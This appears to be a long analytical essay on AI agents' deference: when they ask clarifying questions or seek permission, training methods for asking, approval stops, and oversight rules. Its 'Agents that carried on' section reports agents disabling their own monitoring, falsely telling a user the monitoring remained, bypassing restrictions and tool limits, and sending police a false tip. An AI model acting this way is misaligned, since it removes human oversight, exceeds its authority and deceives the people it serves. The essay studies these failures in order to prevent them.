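Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Few users would accept that rate from an agent they had left alone. As Anthropic notes, the estimate also measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

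Anthropic sells Claude Code, the product it studied, and greater autonomy makes it more useful. Anthropic also used its own model to classify which tasks were complex, which had succeeded and why people intervened, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check the results. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Still, Anthropic published several findings that complicate its case, including the lower human involvement in complex work, and no one else has comparable records of Claude Code use.

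### Later sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. This period partly overlaps with the earlier study's but ends later. The paper estimates who made the decisions, but it doesn't count clarifying questions.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average. That rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

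Most people would happily let Claude decide which files to edit. The planning decisions Claude made, about 30% of the total, matter more for deference. Some were surely trivial or ones the user was glad to hand over, but others may have been choices the user would have wanted to make. The study records who made each decision but not whether the user would have agreed to that, so it can't distinguish delegation from overreach.

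In a typical session, each message from a novice in the subject led Claude to take about five actions, while each message from an expert led to 12. One likely reason is that experts write fuller instructions, which leave less to ask about. Fewer questions would then be legitimate, and the cause would be the users' instructions rather than the model. But Claude rated each user's expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions, so the measure itself links expertise to precise instructions.

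Novices also got worse results. By the strictest measure, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of their sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5 to 7%. Novices are the most likely to leave out something important without realising it, so good questions might help them most, though Anthropic did not test this.

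The mix of work also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, analysing data and writing documents all grew. This shift alone could reduce the number of questions, since an agent fixing a fault often needs the user to report what happened. If such sessions produced twice as many questions as the others, the shift would cut the overall rate by about a tenth, even if Claude behaved as before. But the new work was not obviously easier. Anthropic estimates that the average session's value, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%.

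Both studies exclude sessions in which Claude runs without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. An agent started by a nightly schedule may have nobody to ask. If companies move more work to such runs, people will answer fewer questions per task, but the change would not appear in either study's data.

### Agents that carried on

Companies' incident reports describe cases in which an agent should have stopped. OpenAI published two in October 2026, both involving agents working inside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was making a repair and switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to silence the alerts. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring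 to match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that the monitoring was still there.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but they settled the question themselves by reading routine instructions as permission. Anthropic's automatic reviewer made a similar mistake when it took something a user had said as consent to a risky action. Better coding skill would not have helped the agents, because they lacked permission.

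OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their tasks, not trying to escape oversight. That fits the pressure OpenAI had described when it gave Codex a separate reviewer. But the company also said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false statement to the user is harder to explain by persistence alone, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. ABC News reported that OpenAI was making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether its models tend to evade it.

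Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on access to data, and evading limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description.

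At each restriction in these cases, Claude could have stopped and reported that it could not continue. An agent that treats a restriction as a technical problem will find more ways around it as its skills improve, so greater competence can make this kind of failure more common. No restriction blocked the police tip, but anyone asked to approve the form would probably have refused.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It informed the White House and the agencies concerned, and IANS reported that the company had restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

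These reports show that the agents failed to stop, but they don't prove that training made them defer less. The cause could be a reward for finishing, a misreading of the instructions or a test in which nobody was available to answer. The last possibility matters for Anthropic's cases, which arose in evaluations and internal use. An agent in an automated test often gains nothing by stopping, just as it gains nothing by asking a question in training that nobody answers. Customers' agents work under different conditions and may stop more or less readily.

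### How many cases, out of how many?

Incident reports rarely include the number of occasions on which an agent could have failed in the same way, so readers usually can't work out a failure rate from them. Twenty workarounds would be a 2% failure rate if agents had met 1,000 restrictions and a 40% rate if they had met 50.

One exception comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate is worrying for those conditions, which were far from ordinary. The task was to break into a simulated network, the model had internet access, and the safeguards against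 cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

An incident rate can mislead even when its denominator is published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. The rate across the wider search is one in 120 million, which makes the problem look about 2,500 times rarer, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude little or no chance to break into a system.

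The count of incidents can be incomplete too. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. Deciding which runs belong in the denominator is also hard. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. A fair denominator would include only the runs in which Claude had enough evidence to doubt those instructions.

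AI companies have changed how they report cases of agents overstepping, so the growing number of published cases doesn't show that agents now overstep more often. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a new disclosure process on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic describes its October report as part of an effort to publish such accounts more often. The number of published cases can rise when companies look harder and disclose more, even if their agents behave better.

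Companies could also count the successes. In the wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had picked out. A similar review could record each time an agent met a restriction or needed permission, and whether it stopped, asked or found a way round. People would need to check Claude's judgments, but even a rough count, repeated for each new model on the same kinds of work, would show a trend that a list of incidents can't.

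## Can models be trained to ask when they should?

Ordinary training biases models against asking questions. Several research groups have tried to correct this by rewarding questions based on what happens after the user answers them. Their methods produce more useful questions, but most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated users, and the rewards do little to encourage models to ask for permission.

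### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed what raters compare by having them reply to a clarifying question and read the model's answer before judging whether the exchange gave them what they wanted. Several raters do this for each request, because people who type the same words can mean different things.

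In their experiments, simulated users took the raters' place. Zhang and colleagues used short factual queries that people had typed into Google, many of which had more than one correct answer depending on what the person meant. Each correct answer stood for one user who wanted it. For every query, the model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer, which they compared as follows:

1. A second model plays each user in turn and replies to the clarifying question according to the answer that user wants.
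2. A third model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
3. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users it already satisfies.
4. The higher score wins, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

The winners and losers then serve as training pairs for DPO.

Suppose four people ask who won the football championship in a certain year, two meaning American football and two meaning soccer. A direct answer satisfies at most two of them, so it scores at most 50%. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers three of the four correctly, asking scores 75% and is preferred. If all four meant soccer and the model knows the answer, both options score 100%, so the tie-breaking rule favours answering directly. Answering directly is also preferred if the model would get the answer wrong even after learning the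 sport. The rule therefore discourages questions when the request is already clear or when the model couldn't use the reply.

The method improved the questions. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how well the final answers matched what users wanted (the F1 score, out of 100). Models that always asked scored 32.8 to 36.5 after this training, but 28.3 to 30.9 when an ordinary reward model, trained on single replies, ranked their questions instead. Models that always answered directly scored 21.1 to 24.8.

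Deciding when to ask proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56% of the time, up from 12% before the new training. Its score was 24.3, so it kept only about a quarter of the gain from always asking. In 53.7% of cases, its choice agreed with human judgments of whether the query was ambiguous, barely more than the 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random. It did better (61.9% against 55.4%) at recognising when a query was clear and its direct answer would be right.

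### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each reply the model might give, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over these simulated continuations, of:

task success − length penalty + interactivity rating

Task success is measured by comparing the final document, code or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

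In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking any questions, the original model wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words. A reply that asked about such choices first would have scored zero for immediate task success, since it contained no code. Its reward was much higher when the simulation ran two turns ahead, because the user's answers led to a working function.

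Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version raised the share of coding tests passed from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. They also tested the trained model, CollabLLM, with 201 people writing documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% faster. People took longest with the model that had only been prompted to ask questions, because it often asked unnecessary ones. This is some of the best evidence that training a model to ask questions helps real people, though one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

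A test on different material suggests that the model had partly just become more likely to ask in general. After training on coding conversations, it asked for clarification roughly three times as often on a reading test, both when questions were ambiguous (about 53% of the time, up from 16%) and when they were clear (about 28%, up from 10%).

### Rewarding the information a question gains

Two methods from 2026 reward the question itself. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the method is called CIGAsk, and its reward has three parts:

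Reward = answer score + 0.3 × information gain + ambiguity bonus

Information gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training supplies both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 80%, the information gain is log 2, or 0.69, and adds about 0.21 to the reward. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. Training credits the gain to the question that produced it. This addresses a problem Khebour and Krishnaswamy found, in which useful and redundant questions in the same conversation received the same credit.

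Information gain can reward only the questions a model asks, so the bonus teaches the model when to ask. The bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous query. It subtracts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear query or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the user. In a typical case, the user asks for a tax figure without saying which of two years they mean. Removing parts of the reward showed what each contributed:

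| Reward used in training | Answer score (out of 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row shows that training with a simulated user who answers questions is not always enough. The starting model never asked a question in tests, so reinforcement learning had few questions to reinforce. Prompting also worked poorly. When the untrained model was prompted to choose whether to ask, it asked a question on about 33% of ambiguous queries and 41% of clear ones.

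The model trained with the full method still asks many needless questions. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, 1,000 queries would produce about 140 needed questions and 218 needless ones, so only 39% of the questions would be needed. Another base model, Gemma-2-9B, did much better with the same training, asking questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix, about 83% of its questions would be needed. Its answer score of 0.774 was also higher than the 0.726 reported for an earlier method on the same base model, although the two evaluations differed. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

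Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, left the agent unchanged and trained a small second model to ask questions on its behalf. After the agent uses a tool, this "clarifier" reads the result and decides whether to question the customer. Its reward is:

average log-probability of the customer's true goal, given the question and reply − the same average without them

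The average is over the tokens (roughly, words) in a written description of the goal, so that long goals don't count for more. Staying silent earns 0, and a question earns less than that if it only adds distracting text that makes the goal seem less likely.

Researchers trained a clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that asks clarifying questions, on retail customer service and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success across the two domains rose from 15.4% without a clarifier to 17.8% with the trained one. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, while an untrained one asked 4.2 and slightly lowered success. Training rewarded questions for information gain. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of each question's quality, success fell to 13.2%.

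Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. These gains are small, and on the airline tasks 2 percentage points is one task. But the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded only 18% of the time even with the customer's full instructions, so the missing facts it could get from better questions could not have helped it much more.

### What the model learns from its simulated user

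A simulated user can be too helpful. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user withhold information unless the question was specific, because otherwise the clarifier could earn its reward with generic questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, always asking a clarifying question raised answer scores even on unambiguous queries, from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2. But the simulated user knew the target answer. The evaluation discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have hinted at it. Real users who don't know the answer couldn't give such hints.

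Training with an unreliable simulated user has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the share of ambiguous queries that the trained model asked about fell from 87% to 46%. The smaller simulator's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one of eight cases checked. It makes sense to ask an unreliable person less often, but a model trained this way may also ask too few questions of users who would give good answers.

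Rewarding questions can also produce questions that nobody needs. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) warned that a model trained only on good questions may forget how to answer and "instead always ask questions", so they also trained it on the answers it gave after its best conversations. HiL-Bench's training reward carries a similar risk because every task had something to ask about. Deng and colleagues reward the agent for learning any part of the customer's goal, whether or not it would change what the agent does, and do not penalize it for taking up the customer's time.

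### A threshold that ignores the stakes

CIGAsk's bonus implies an asking threshold. Let p be the chance that a query is ambiguous, and ρ the size of the bonus. Asking earns pρ − (1 − p)ρ on average, while answering earns −pρ. Asking is therefore better when:

p > 1/3

The size of the bonus cancels out, so a larger ρ pushes the model harder towards the same threshold. The rest of the reward shifts the threshold somewhat, because the model gets more reward when a question improves the answer.

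Treating a missed question as twice as bad as a needless one gives a threshold of one third. That might suit questions about financial tables, but it would be far too high before an agent deletes a database. The 6.7% threshold in the asking rule's worked example would require treating a missed question as 14 times as bad. A designer could set this ratio for each training task according to the harm a mistake would do. That might help with the weakness that AGENTABSTAIN exposed, where models stopped about equally often whether or not the task would change anything. However, neither of the 2026 methods was tested with stakes that varied in this way.

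The best number of questions is also hard to learn from information gain alone. When Deng and colleagues forced their clarifier to ask more, average success peaked at over 21%, with a limit of around 16 questions per task. Unforced, the clarifier asked far fewer and reached 17.8%, so it may not have asked enough. The experiment doesn't measure how many questions customers would tolerate, though, and few would accept 16 about a single order.

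### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Developers' written guidance leaves much of this balance to the model's judgment. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This discourages needless questions about small details, but an agent still has to judge which details are small.

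OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found little change in philosophy or practice and criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. This matters for asking because a model rarely needs guidance on whether to question a hopelessly vague request or confirm a trivial one.

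Anthropic also relies heavily on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to bad values, limited knowledge (including of their context), or a lack of wisdom in applying what they know. A well-timed question can supply missing knowledge. The constitution plays a central part in training, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it, so written aims are weak evidence of how often a model asks.

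### Why permission needs a different reward

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that its user wants an old folder deleted, but the user has not authorised the deletion. If the user would say yes, asking first and deleting at once lead to the same result, and Zhang and colleagues' rule breaks that tie in favour of deleting at once. Under CIGAsk, the "yes" raises the probability of the correct action from 98% to at most 100%, which adds at most 0.006 to the reward. If the training label marks the request as clear, the bonus term then subtracts 0.3. CollabLLM's length penalty also counts against asking, though its interactivity rating might offset this.

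All three methods would therefore tend to train the agent not to ask for this approval, much as Bao and colleagues' retail agent learned to proceed without hearing the customer's "yes". Adding simulated users who sometimes refuse would help only partly, because the agent would still skip the request whenever it was confident that the user would agree.

A designer could instead penalise the agent for acting without permission, whatever the result. Let r be the chance that an action needs permission the agent doesn't have, P the penalty for taking it anyway, and c the cost of asking. Considering only these two costs, the agent should ask when:

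rP > c

With a penalty of 1 and a deduction of 0.05 for asking, the agent should ask whenever r is above 5%. The formula doesn't include the agent's confidence that the user would agree. Training would also need tasks in which the user has already given permission, or the agent could learn to ask every time. Some simulated users would have to refuse, because if they all say yes, an agent that ignores the reply does as well as one that obeys it.

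Training on closely matched examples might help the agent recognise the difference. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to teach a model when it had asked enough questions to make a medical diagnosis. They looked for a conversation in which the latest question and answer sharply improved the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled it as a point to stop. They then replaced that question and answer with less useful ones, so that the right choice was to continue. The model learned from both versions, with a written explanation of each choice. For permission, the two versions could differ only in whether the user has approved the deletion. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but such pairs would make it harder for a model to rely on irrelevant cues, such as conversation length.

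Much less evidence has been published on training models to respect the limits of their authority than on training them to ask clarifying questions. The closest comes from Anthropic, which trains Claude on documents that reflect its constitution, on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and in a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. All three methods reduced misconduct in test scenarios that differed from the training and tempted the model to misbehave. Better example responses helped consistently, as did simple additions such as descriptions of tools that the model never used. This suggests that training can improve conduct beyond the situations it covers. But a model that resists an obvious temptation may still take a routine instruction as permission to do more than the user intended.

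Penalties and matched examples both depend on someone deciding which actions the user has authorised. The students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios often voted to let the agent take an action that the user had not requested. If penalties were based on labels like theirs, training would teach the agent to take unrequested actions.

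## What can product design, contracts and regulation do?

Companies and users will push even a well-trained model to ask less often as long as its questions take long to answer. Designers can reduce that pressure by making questions quicker to answer. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, estimates that a question takes the user ten minutes if answering it means opening three browser tabs, and ten seconds if it comes with two or three options and the agent's recommendation. These are guesses on the blog of Kin, a company that sells approval software. If a mistake wastes an hour, these figures lower the asking rule's threshold from about a 17% chance of a mistake to about 0.3%, so many more questions are worth the interruption. But a ready-made recommendation may also make it easier to say yes without thinking.

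### Several agents sharing one person

The downside of asking a question also depends on which other agents are waiting. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one human. Each agent has some work it can do now but lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can either search old records for the fact or do its other work. It can also send the human a question and continue either one while it waits for an answer. If a search finds the fact first, the agent withdraws the question. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

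The aim is to minimise the combined cost of delay, searches, notifications and the human's time in answering. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact, so at some point the agent should give up. If the agent has no other work, its question is waiting and the human is busy, another search is worthwhile when:

chance the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay / chance the human is free) > cost of the search

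In Wang and colleagues' example, an answer and a period's delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the human is free half the time. The agent should keep searching until the chance of success drops to about 3.3%. When it should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the human with a notification. It should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

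An agent that has other work to do may do best to ask sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and a single search will settle whether they do. A notification now costs 1, and the other costs are as before. The expected total costs are:

| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the human is busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
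| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for a human, so it should try a quick search first. An agent with other work should ask at once, because it can do that work while the human answers, whereas searching would delay the work. Asking at once saves very little time, but it raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. A company that judged this agent by its escalation rate would conclude that the agent had got worse.

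Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each agent separately can always put the waiting questions in the best order. In their example, the human is always free and three tasks are waiting. Task A is the most urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the human can answer it. The table shows the expected total cost for each choice of which question to answer first.

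| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only tasks A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first, because delaying A does more harm. If task C is also waiting, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. It is then better to answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed and free the human to answer C. C's arrival changes nothing about A or B, so any score calculated for each task separately would rank them the same way in both cases and be wrong in one.

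The proposed policy estimates each task's cost separately, then adds a cost for each pair of tasks that might delay each other. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once before asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

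A simpler policy, in which each agent weighs its own costs and ignores the other agents, achieved most of that saving. The full policy, which coordinates the agents, beat it by only 1.1% on average, though the gap grew with the queue and was 12.1% with 48 tasks. A developer with three or four agents could therefore get most of the benefit by having each agent compare the cost of searching with the cost of asking.

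The savings also depend on generous assumptions. In the model, answers and successful searches are always correct, and the system has accurate figures for how likely a search is to succeed and how often the human is free. The most important assumption for deference is that an agent never acts on a guess. Real agents often do, and a badly designed reward encourages it. The model shows how to allocate a person's attention among questions that agents are willing to ask, but it doesn't cover approval requests.

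Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with GPT-6.1 Sol making purchasing decisions and a scripted human answering. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11.2% compared with agents that ignored each other if the human was free only a quarter of the time, and nothing if the human was always free. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely between groups.

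### How Anthropic's staff triage requests

Anthropic's employees already have more agents than they can attend to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour staff worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, halving the wait would shorten a 100-minute session to 60 minutes.

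That is a strong commercial reason to reduce the number of requests or the time each takes. But a waiting agent costs little in itself, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

One engineer in the study complained that agents' trivial requests sound as alarming as their urgent ones. Staff have responded with tools to monitor their agents, including an agent that triages other agents' requests. Monitoring also takes attention, and the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

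It is unclear how well the triage works. An agent that drops requests it considers trivial could prevent humans from being consulted, just as a badly trained model does. It would be safer to let the agent reorder the queue without removing anything, and to have people check a sample of the requests it puts at the bottom.

Staff have also written down more of what agents need to know. Fortin reports that their standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Each instruction can keep the same question from coming up again, but instructions and records go out of date. Agents kept sending one employee requests for T-shirts and mugs after that person's role had changed, because an old document about company merchandise still listed their name. Wang and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of error, since it assumes that a successful search always finds the right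 answer.

### Stops that don't depend on confidence

A fixed stop makes an agent wait for approval before certain actions, however confident the model is. This helps when the agent is confidently wrong or doesn't ask for permission it needs, problems that making questions less burdensome doesn't solve. In Kin's software, for example, the user chooses "Allow", "Ask me" or "Block" for each action and account, and a server checks the rule every time an agent tries to act. Fortin recommends a short list of actions that always need a person's approval: sending anything outside the team, merging code into the main version, deleting data and spending money.

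Training that discourages questions can't remove a check that happens outside the model. A stop on sending forms to outsiders would have held back the tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a police department. The same kind of check would also have been a natural safeguard for the retail agent that learned to proceed without the customer's "yes".

Fixed stops miss mistakes inside permitted actions. An agent allowed to edit files can build a report on the wrong definition of a business day without triggering a stop. Fixed stops also miss harm done through permitted commands. The OpenAI staff who allowed every command beginning with "python" had in effect allowed deletions, since a Python program can delete files. A limit on single purchases doesn't control total spending. If purchases above $100 need approval, an agent can still make ten at $90 each without asking, so the limit should apply to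 a running total.

How well a stop works depends on the person who responds to it, and Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen. Keeping the list of stops short should prevent some of that decline. If a developer's agents take 2,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample, stopping only those would produce 16 approval requests a day. If file edits made up 20% of actions, stopping for each of them too would add about 400 requests, and the developer would soon approve them by reflex.

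The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a short list is not enough. The request also has to make the decision clear. Claude Code's plans seem to do this, since users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts.

Bulk approval can bring the problem back in another form. When an app sends more than ten requests in a minute, Kin groups the rest so the user can answer them all at once. This saves clicking, but if a group contains 39 routine messages and one addressed to the wrong customer, a single "yes" sends all 40. Grouping is safer when the actions are nearly identical and the software shows any that differ.

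Designers can remove some of an agent's stops for approval by making its actions reversible. Moving files to a Trash folder, or holding an email for ten minutes, lets the user undo a mistake without approving every step. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it doesn't authorize the agent to do anything it wasn't already allowed to do. For payments and permanent deletions, stopping for approval is still more reliable.

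### Targets that count missed cases

A manager who rewards a team for a lower escalation rate may be rewarding it for an assistant that fails to ask humans when it should. A better target would also limit the number of missed escalations, as estimated by an audit. The two updates compared earlier cut escalations equally, but if the target also allowed no more than 20 misses per 1,000 tasks, only the team behind version A would be rewarded, because version A had 8 misses and version B had 64.

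An audit's result depends partly on luck. If misses are limited to 2% of unescalated tasks, a team passes an audit of 300 such tasks with no more than six misses. A team whose true rate was exactly 2% would exceed six about 40% of the time, so its bonus shouldn't depend on a single audit. The team also shouldn't decide what counts as a miss, since it could meet the target by narrowing the definition.

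Contracts could also penalize sellers for wrongly withholding hand-offs to a person. Under pay-per-resolution pricing, a seller can earn 99 cents when a customer who needed a person gives up without saying so. If the buyer audits one conversation in 20 and charges the seller for each wrongly withheld hand-off it finds, the charge would have to exceed $19.80 (20 × 99 cents) to make these failures unprofitable. Alternatively, the buyer could use the sample to estimate the total. Ten missed hand-offs in the sample would imply about 200 overall, and charging just over 99 cents for each of the 200 would have the same effect.

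Even then, the seller would earn nothing for handing a conversation to a human promptly and correctly. The buyer could pay for these hand-offs too, as Intercom's customers do when a procedure is designed to end in one. But if the seller earned as much for a hand-off as for a resolution, it could save effort by passing on easy conversations, so the auditors would also have to look for needless hand-offs.

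No organisation is publicly known to use a target that combines the escalation rate with an audited count of missed hand-offs, or a contract that charges for hand-offs the assistant should have made but didn't. Zendesk comes closest. It automatically checks whether each conversation ended in a resolution, but the check doesn't reward correct hand-offs or add a charge for missed ones. Buyers would probably have to ask for such terms, and many buyers also want fewer hand-offs.

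### Reporting rules for robotaxis

California collects figures on stopped robotaxis through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles adopted its rules on immobilised cars in April 2026. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, counts any stop of 120 seconds or more when a car can't proceed without outside help. Companies report these stops quarterly.

A useful side effect of the 120-second minimum is that a company can improve its figure by answering questions faster, as well as by asking fewer, because a question that staff answer in ten seconds doesn't count. But a car that drives on when it should have asked also improves the figure, so regulators need to read the count of stops alongside a count of illegal or dangerous manoeuvres, such as passing a stopped school bus.

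Waymo objects that the count includes ordinary traffic delays and can't show which cars needed help. That is a good reason not to treat every stop as a failure, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures, since a company could publish the total with the causes it knows and review a random sample of the remaining stops.

Waymo's other objection is confidentiality. Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish data, but a regulator can still collect it in confidence. Outsiders then can't check the regulator's conclusions. Waymo also told the Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking to address.

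Some laws regulate the remote staff directly, as California's SB 1246 will from 2028. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the version before the legislature in April also covered emergency procedures, manual override systems and data management, and set civil penalties for violations.

Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November 2026, would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to vehicles. A required ratio could remove one reason to suppress requests for help. If a company must employ one operator for every 20 cars however often the cars request help, it saves no wages by reducing requests. The rule would also force a company with very capable cars to pay for staff it didn't need, so the city would have to revise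 the ratio as the technology improved.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal rules on remote assistance were still only proposals in December 2026. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey introduced on 29 January, would make the federal road-safety regulator require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These reports would let people calculate stoppages per mile, but the announcement doesn't mention counting requests for help.

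A second bill would be more relevant here. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and connection delays, along with "robust reporting requirements". He doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

If that reporting gave only a count of requests, it would add to the pressure to suppress them. In a letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office acknowledged that remote operators may be "an important redundancy mechanism". Reports that covered response times, wrong answers and audited misses would fit that view better, because a company could then do well by asking at the right moments.

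Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft federal bill would bar states from regulating automated vehicles that have a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) on file with the federal regulator. The bill may still allow state rules on vehicles already in use, so its effect on California's reporting rules is uncertain. Representative Lori Trahan called the draft "incredibly important" but asked for more data on unexpected stoppages. Similar bills failed in 2017, 2020 and 2021.

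### Human oversight and the right to reach a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

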